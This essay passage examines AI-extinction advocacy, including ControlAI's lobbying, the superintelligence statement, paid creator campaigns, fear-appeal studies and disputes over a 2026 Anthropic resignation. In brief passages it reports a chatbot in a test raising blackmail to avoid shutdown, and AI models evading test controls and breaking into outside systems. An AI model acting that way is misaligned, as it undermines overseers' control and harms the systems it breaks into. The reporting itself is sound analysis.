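*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. The two writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They counted 125 supporters in the sixteen months to May 2026, nearly eight a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, gained fewer than four a month, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European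 Union, gained about seven.

The ranking changes if one counts only MPs. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 sit in the Lords. That leaves roughly three MPs a month, about the same as Zero Hour and fewer than half as many as the People's Pledge. This is still impressive for about three staff working on a subject few MPs had considered, whereas the other two campaigns started with well-known issues.

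Parliament has talked more about superintelligence as a result, but it has not legislated. The Lords held two debates. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel also introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

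Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to a count by lgonza and the co-author.

### A duke, an admiral and a papal adviser

The Future of Life Institute sought a much wider range of allies. On 22 October 2025 it released a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the signatories rarely appear together. Those on the right included Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's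 national security adviser, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti.

CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* described the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while his White House was loosening limits on AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the American government stepped in. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later passed 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

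A list like this is hard to describe as a sect. Evangelical pastors have their own beliefs about the end of the world, which did not come from LessWrong. The signers also gave different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous and immoral, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "turn us all into slop junkies". The list therefore shows broad support for a demand but much less agreement that AI will kill everyone, and the signatures of non-experts such as the duke are not evidence that it might.

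Even the demand was open to interpretation. The institute called it a prohibition, but Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. But unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, this one asked AI companies to give up a great deal. Tegmark wrote to the heads of the major American developers and did not expect them to sign, which makes the statement much harder to dismiss as their marketing.

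### Paying the messengers

By 2026 some groups had decided that the public would rather hear from people it already watched. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced online creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

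ControlAI paid for videos on other channels because they reached far more people than its own. The videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of *SciShow*, the science programme of the YouTube star Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told the fellows to drop the jargon. He practises on strangers in bars and airports, telling them "I think we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more. Another speaker, Drew Spartz, had made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million views. This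 is a good way to find an audience, but it also rewards creators for picking the most lurid detail, and view counts don't measure what viewers believed afterwards.

The paid contracts, quotas and monthly budget strengthen the charge about advocates' motives. David Sacks had already blamed his "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Advocates can answer that their opponents spend far more, though that doesn't make a paid message more trustworthy. García Martínez cites up to $200 million for two political funds that favour faster AI development, against $1.2 million a year at the institute's planned rate. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complained instead that money on both sides had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

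Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly the opposite worry, that many advocates were "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. He denied that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies.

Some of the creators plainly weren't reciting a script. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is mostly women and includes many people in Africa and its diaspora, talks mainly about work. Green has also interviewed, without sponsorship, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told the newspaper that he takes all these views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His candour counts against the idea that ControlAI had bought his opinion. It also means that his presence in the sponsored episode isn't a sign that he shares the fear, so viewers have to judge its arguments for themselves.

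## 2025 and 2026: experiments on what alarming messages do

MIRI thinks blunt warnings persuade people, while moderates think they put people off. Both sides had mostly relied on conversations at dinners, endorsements and view counts as evidence. Psychologists have tested frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, since the early 1950s, usually on dental hygiene, smoking or dangerous driving.

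In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave an early account of how alarming messages fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the three defensive reactions they identified: people stop paying attention, they forget the threat or play it down, or they turn on the person warning them. Calling that person a cultist would be an example of the third.

### Fear, and something to do about it

The best-known theory of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a listener first judges whether the threat is serious and whether it could happen to her. If she thinks it couldn't, she ignores the message. If the threat alarms her, she then judges whether the recommended action would work and whether she can take it, two beliefs that researchers call "efficacy".

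*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the model's two possible responses to an alarming message, danger control and fear control. A smoker who feels at risk and thinks he can quit will try to reduce the danger. A smoker who feels just as much at risk but thinks he can't quit may reduce his fear instead, perhaps by deciding that doctors exaggerate.

Extinction by AI looks like a hard case for this model. The threat could hardly be more severe, but the listener can't remove it by changing her own habits. She can write to a legislator, who might support a treaty that other governments might sign. The model predicts that many such listeners will deny the danger.

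Advocates could use the model to explain away their critics by saying that people call AI risk a cult because it frightens them. That would be the genetic fallacy again, because a frightened critic can still have a good argument. Many critics also don't seem frightened.

Tests have also gone against the model's most pessimistic prediction. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group; if the message had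 no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such a statement. These statements seem to help, but frightening people without them did not usually backfire. The comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

They also found that fear appeals worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (effect size 0.43), than for a repeated one, such as exercising (0.21). Signing a petition about AI is closer to getting vaccinated. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of fear, the more frightening message did no better. The estimated difference was −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24, so either level could still have a modest advantage.

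Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of situation in which fear appeals reliably backfired, but individual results varied widely around the average. In one group of 52 smokers from 1966, the effect was −1.57, a large move in the wrong direction. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes an ongoing dispute among researchers, in which one camp argues that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns personal risks that people can reduce by themselves.

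### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since no one can stop it alone and some people doubt the danger. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven methods of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a literary passage. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

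The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share on social media a fact about cutting emissions from food, and effort on a tedious task. Participants could do up to eight pages of picking out numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. But people who read it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. Among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change, it seemed to reduce support for climate policies, even though it made many of the same people more willing to share.

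The result for trees is less certain than the one for sharing. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had spent several minutes on a survey may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some messages still had a negative effect, but five others had a positive one. Sharing was easier to increase because it takes one click.

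A smaller experiment found a similar gap between feeling and action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or a letter about the same two futures. A chatbot wrote the letters, some in the voice of the parent's own child. Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for future generations than parents who read the report. They were no more likely to support a package of climate policies, and the letters had no detectable effect on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters described a good future as well as a bad one, so this was only partly a test of fear.

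### Fear against hope

There is much less research on warnings about AI. Apart from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, the best-designed study is *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might become extremely powerful. One was written to frighten readers, one was more hopeful and one mixed the two.

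All three articles made readers rate the danger higher than the control group did, and the frightening one raised their ratings most. The hopeful article produced the most support for regulation, partly because it also made readers more confident that regulation would work, as Witte's model would predict. But the frightening article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so which article worked better depended on the policy an advocate wanted. Readers of both the frightening and the hopeful articles were more inclined to seek further information and discuss the subject.

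### Jobs, children and extinction

The strongest case against talking to the public about extinction comes from people who take the danger seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act but have failed to mobilise anyone else. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, children and relationships instead.

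For their main evidence, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Everyone did this fifteen times, so each person saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

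This ranking is useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but it can't show that messages about extinction fail. Every question made participants choose a best and a worst message, so some theme had to finish last even if all of them work. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction does better than no message. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

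Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which was about zero without it. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

In the rest of the paper, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people don't respond because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they are inferring this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

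The point about death relies on terror management theory, according to which people reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions about fear appeals, and the evidence supported none of them. In same-day measurements, messages that mentioned death had an average effect size of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. This may be a hint that mentioning death weakens a warning, but it doesn't show that people reject the warning altogether.

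In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about mortal danger and still function, and that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of it. That remark could be read as a sign of a sect. A more mundane explanation is that only people who were moved by the warnings joined the field.

They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and which they say changed public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not abstract to them. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a visible AI disaster would make warnings of extinction easier to believe.

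They suggest that laws passed because of today's harms would also help against catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits. Campaigners who recruit people over jobs while privately caring most about extinction would also give critics evidence for the charge about their motives.

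Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm, the same story worked with men and women, conservative and liberal. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moves to emerging ones, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ends with future catastrophes. A speaker who uses this order can still be open about catastrophic risks. But focus groups are small, and finding that one order works doesn't show that starting with catastrophe would do worse.

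### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when articles describe it in human terms. Across 718 Americans, such language made little or no difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group a packet called "Doomsday" of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One excerpt compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons and included the phrase "the clock ticking".

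One hundred people read the packet, and the researchers kept the 97 who correctly answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions. These readers answered questions about AI before and after reading it. The researchers reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means that the data are ten times as likely if opinions shifted as if they didn't. A high Bayes factor is strong evidence of a shift, but the shift may be small.

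| Subject | What the evidence favoured | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | A change, towards a more negative view | 147,324 |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | A change, towards less confidence | 37 |
| AI replacing human work | Little or no change | 7 |
| Users' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 5 |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 3 |
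| Humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive | – |

The last row is surprising, since loss of control is what most people who warn of extinction fear. The packet left readers gloomier about AI in general, but there is no clear evidence that it persuaded them of the danger of losing control. That would disappoint an advocate who wants the public to understand the argument. But 97 people is a small sample, and "inconclusive" means only that the data were insufficient to tell either way.

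The finding about safety tests is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repeating questions, Hou and colleagues asked different ones on that subject before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If people tended to answer the later questions more doubtfully, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever they had read. Readers of the other packets answered the same questions and could have served as a check, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. The finding about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because it came from a single question.

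### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections, asking for example whether language models might understand human values better than older designs because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

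Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the reported medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". When the middle of a group lies near the boundary between two ranges, a few people crossing it will move the median by 20 points. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

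Who moved is more interesting than how far.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and also went up.

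Advocates can argue that most of the experts kept their estimates because they had already heard the arguments, while newcomers were hearing strong ones for the first time. The results could also mean, as a sceptic might argue, that the talk worked best on people who were least able to spot its flaws. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew less, which doesn't fit either explanation very well. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers.

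Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates changed tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused. But an hour-long talk by a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing that everyone might die. Its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About half the people in the room are missing from the results, including 40 who completed the first survey but not the second, some of whom may have left unimpressed. The study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk. People may also have felt some pressure to give the answer the evening had been leading up to, though the survey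 was anonymous. The speaker was one of the paper's two authors, Kestin and Soares, who acknowledge most of these limits.

### Three minutes of reading

*Effective AI Outreach*, by Noah Wilson, reports the most encouraging figures for advocates but has the weakest evidence. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. Twenty were friends and family, and he paid to recruit the other 80 through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. On average they spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

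Wilson asked people after they had read the text whether it had changed their minds, which people are poor at judging, and he had not measured their concern beforehand. The survey also offered three ways to answer "more concerned" (slightly, moderately or much) and only one way to answer "less", so someone choosing at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. The study had no control group, and his friends and family had already had months of conversation about AI.

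The highest-scoring text was a story in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. The lowest-scoring text explained in general terms why AI systems with many different goals might seek resources and resist being switched off. This fits Alexander's preference for a duller plot in which companies hand over control for profit. But only 25 people read each text, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

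Wilson says the pilot confirmed that public opinion is easy to influence, and cites a "moderate" effect size. That statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much responses differed between the four texts. The study can't establish how much the texts influenced people because it had no comparison group.

### Later, and in the real world

The AI studies took their measurements within minutes and mostly recorded what people said. Health research has the same weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had counted how many people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

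In the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect of alarming messages was at least as large after more than two weeks as on the same day, though few studies waited that long to measure it. None of the AI studies tested for warning fatigue, which would require warning people several times and then measuring whether they had stopped listening.

A few older studies in the same collection compared one exposure with several. In one from 1969, the effect was 0.37 after a single exposure and 0.10 after several. In another, from 1973, it fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In a third, from 1977, the effect was negative after one exposure and slightly more negative after several. Each group had between 27 and 60 people, so chance could easily explain these results. Still, the effect was lower after more exposures in all three studies,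 and someone should repeat these experiments with warnings about AI.

Paid participants also have to read what researchers give them, which largely rules out the first of Janis and Feshbach's defences, not paying attention. Even so, in the experiment with letters from the future, 32% of the parents who passed the attention checks didn't open both scenarios they were supposed to read. Outside an experiment, where nobody is paid to read, far more people would scroll past such messages.

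### Does a warning make the speaker look like a cultist?

None of these studies of AI warnings reports asking participants what they thought of the person who gave the warning. Kestin and Soares asked only about AI and the audience, not whether Soares seemed honest, sensible or fanatical. So the central claim in the dispute between MIRI and the moderates, that blunt language makes advocates look like a sect, seems untested.

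Whether frank warnings harm a speaker's reputation matters partly because speakers adjust what they say to protect it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and treats the difficulty of talking about extinction as a danger in its own right. If frank warnings don't harm the speaker, people are holding back unnecessarily.

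Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing a broad sample of the public one of five short videos, all with the same actor. In the comparison video, she would talk about an ordinary topic, such as AI's electricity use. In the other four, she would warn about extinction, saying either that AI will kill everyone or that there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, and asking for either a worldwide halt or a law on safety testing. Blunt advocates usually combine certainty with a drastic demand, and this design would show which of the two does the damage. The researchers could also tell half the viewers that she is a university professor and the other half that she belongs to an online community devoted to AI risk.

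Viewers would first describe her in their own words, because asking straight away whether she sounded like a cult member would put the idea into their heads. They would then rate her honesty, her expertise and how likely she would be to change her mind if the evidence changed. Next, they would choose whether to watch another of her videos and whether to give part of their payment to a group that campaigns on AI. The researchers would ask again a month later.

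Suppose 10% of viewers spontaneously compare her to a cultist or religious fanatic after one version, and 15% do after another. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 690 people per version, or roughly 3,450 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times that total.

At the one-month follow-up, half the viewers could also read a newspaper column that calls people like her a doomsday cult. If the column hurt her reputation more among viewers who had heard the blunt version, the moderates would be right that blunt language makes people more likely to accept the label. If it hurt her reputation equally whichever version they had heard, softening the message would not protect her.

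## September 2026: a resignation and the claim that the alarm was staged

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a start-up that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests. It reported a fourth case in September, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

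Late on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that such systems would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".

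According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the competitive pressure on it. He did not call the work fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make that choice alone. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

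He seems to have expected the charge that the alarm was staged. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Within a day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

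By Wednesday, 9 September, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. Coxon gave interviews to Axios and *Wired*, and on Thursday Fox News Radio released his conversation with the presenter Bret Baier, *One on One* (Markey, 2026). Lawmakers also joined the discussion. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications staff, describes how Anthropic lost control of its safety story in 48 hours and identifies the colleagues who agreed with Coxon as a bigger problem for the company than Coxon himself.

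Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when many similar ones had not. The summer's break-ins are probably part of the answer, since readers no longer had to imagine an AI getting out of a test. Hubinger's reply probably helped too. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", nobody still in charge of safety there responded, as Hubinger did, that the warning was right and there was no plan. Critics offered a third explanation, that somebody had staged the alarm.

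### Who was supposed to have staged it

Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op, short for "psychological operation", the military term for spreading messages to influence a population. He was claiming that this particular alarm was staged, without denying that the danger is real. He signed the pause letter of 2023, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%, and in September backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown.

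Musk also had conflicting financial interests in a slowdown. It could hold back Anthropic, which competes with his own AI business, but his company SpaceX could lose a very large customer. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Anthropic's stock market filings, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", saw the alarm as a practised effective altruist media campaign. He knows some of the people involved because he was director of research at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea", that a superintelligence without carefully designed goals would almost certainly destroy humanity.

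Goertzel's version of the charge could be true even if nobody lied, and part of it is plainly true. By the spring of 2026 advocates were training online creators, paying for videos and briefing hundreds of legislators, so a media operation existed before Coxon resigned. To support the rest, Goertzel would need evidence that this operation produced the resignation rather than making use of it afterwards.

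On the left, Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, and Philip Ball, in *Prospect*, held that the industry itself supplies the story of AI doom. In this theory, investors hear the warning as a sales pitch, because a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth a fortune. This has some force against a chief executive who describes the apocalypse while raising money, but it fits Hubinger's post badly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and learning that the company has no plan for controlling its future product gives a buyer a reason to pay less. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called the post something "no public relations team would have signed off on".

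A weaker version of Ball's argument still holds. Most of what the public hears about superintelligence comes from people who work or have worked for AI companies, including Coxon, and they naturally talk about the dangers that interest them. That could distort public debate even if they are all sincere.

An account linked to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country. The line recalls Trump's promise in 2019 that America would never be a socialist country. The post shows how much the argument had become about which side people were on, but it isn't evidence of whether Coxon's resignation was genuine.

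The conservative blog Legal Insurrection reported the resignation under a headline noting that the warnings had coincided with a push for new regulations (Stauffer, 2026, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*). Such coincidences are easy to find, so this one is weak evidence of planning. Suppose, using an invented figure, that somebody is pushing for new AI rules in eight weeks out of ten. An unplanned resignation would then coincide with a push 80% of the time and a planned one at most 100% of the time, so the coincidence would raise the odds of planning by at most a quarter. The summer's break-ins also gave lawmakers a reason to act and Coxon a reason to leave, which could explain the timing without any planning. He told *Wired* that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak.

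David Sacks made the more familiar complaint when Amodei proposed legislation in November. He called it "regulatory capture", which happens when the companies a law is supposed to restrain shape it for their own benefit. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay accused the people it called "bootleggers" of the same thing. The accusation is worth taking seriously when a chief executive proposes the rules, but it makes little sense against a researcher who has just given up his stake in the company.

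Sacks faced questions about his own motives. According to Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, the newspaper reported in September that Trump officials had privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The fact that they looked into this does not establish that he could, and he could be right about the legislation even if he stood to gain.

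The accusers can't all be right, because they blame different people. The campaigners Goertzel blames want governments to restrain the companies, while in Ball's account the companies profit from the fear. Émile Torres's argument that Anthropic is itself an effective altruist organisation could connect the two accounts, but then the movement would have staged an attack on its own company shortly before selling shares in it, with the company's head of alignment conceding the main point.

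### The publicist

The most specific accusation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, an online magazine that Mike Solana founded while working for the venture capital firm Founders Fund. A user of a conservative forum reposted the magazine's X announcement as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026). In it, the magazine said Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation, but its sources said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. One source, whom the magazine described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

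The story spread quickly on the right. RedState covered it the next morning in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" is slang for documentary proof, but Pirate Wires' announcement cited unnamed sources and quoted neither Coxon nor DEY. It also gave no dates for the denial or the start of the firm's work.

Those dates determine whether Coxon misled reporters. If he denied having help while a publicist was arranging his schedule, he misled them about a simple fact, and people should trust him less on other things that only he can vouch for. If he made the denial on Wednesday morning and hired someone that afternoon, when many television producers wanted to interview him, the denial was true when he made it, but he should have corrected it later.

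The claim about Soares is more serious because it implies that somebody at the firm knew what was coming. That would be evidence of coordination, but it would not show that the firm wrote the thread or talked Coxon into resigning. A man about to quit in public might well warn a few people who would be asked about it.

Even if the whole report is accurate, it does little to show that Coxon was pretending. Someone who really believes that everyone may die within a few years has good reason to want professional help in saying so. A cynic would want the same help, so the fact that someone sought it is little evidence either way.

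Frances Haugen faced a similar attack after she left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. The firm of Bill Burton, a former Obama spokesman, handled her publicity, and opponents used that to portray her as a political operative. But her publicity had no effect on what the documents contained, and reporters and regulators could read them for themselves. Coxon was in a weaker position because much of what he offered was his own judgement. He also did not allege hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to.

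Undisclosed publicity work is harmful because it can make one source look like several. A viewer who sees Coxon on one channel and Soares on another may think that two people raised the alarm independently in the same week. If one office booked both, the second interview adds much less than it seems to. That isn't a reason to ignore either man's arguments, but advocates who use a publicist should say so when asked, particularly when they are asking to be trusted.

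### What giving up shares can show

Coxon answered the charge about his motives by telling Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, so he gave up his by leaving. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an act reveals a hidden quality only if it is worth doing for people who have that quality and not for people who lack it. A cynic in Coxon's position would resign only if he expected to gain more from fame than he gave up. A sincere person would also value acting on his conscience, so he might resign even if fame alone didn't make up for the loss. Resigning therefore distinguishes the two only if the loss is greater than the expected gain from fame, but less than that gain plus the value of acting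 on conscience.

Suppose, using invented figures, that resigning costs $2 million and the fame it brings is worth $500,000. A cynic would stay, so a person who leaves is probably sincere. If the fame is worth $3 million, a cynic and a sincere person would both leave, and an observer could not tell them apart by the resignation.

Nobody has published the real figures, but the timing of Coxon's resignation is some evidence against a cynical motive. A cynic could have waited two more months, collected some shares and then given the same speech. Leaving early makes most sense for someone who either couldn't bear to stay or didn't care much about the money. The argument isn't conclusive, because giving up the shares improved the story and the break-ins might have dropped out of the news by November. It also assumes that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, whereas Stauffer says six weeks.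 None of his shares would have vested on that account either, but he would have had to wait another four and a half months for them, so leaving early would be weaker evidence against cynicism.

Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. He could profit from his own warning if talk of extinction inflates the value of AI companies, as critics on the left believe, but he could lose money if it leads to strict regulation. The shares therefore support the charge about his motives only when it comes from critics who think the alarm is good for business, not from those who think it is meant to shut the business down.

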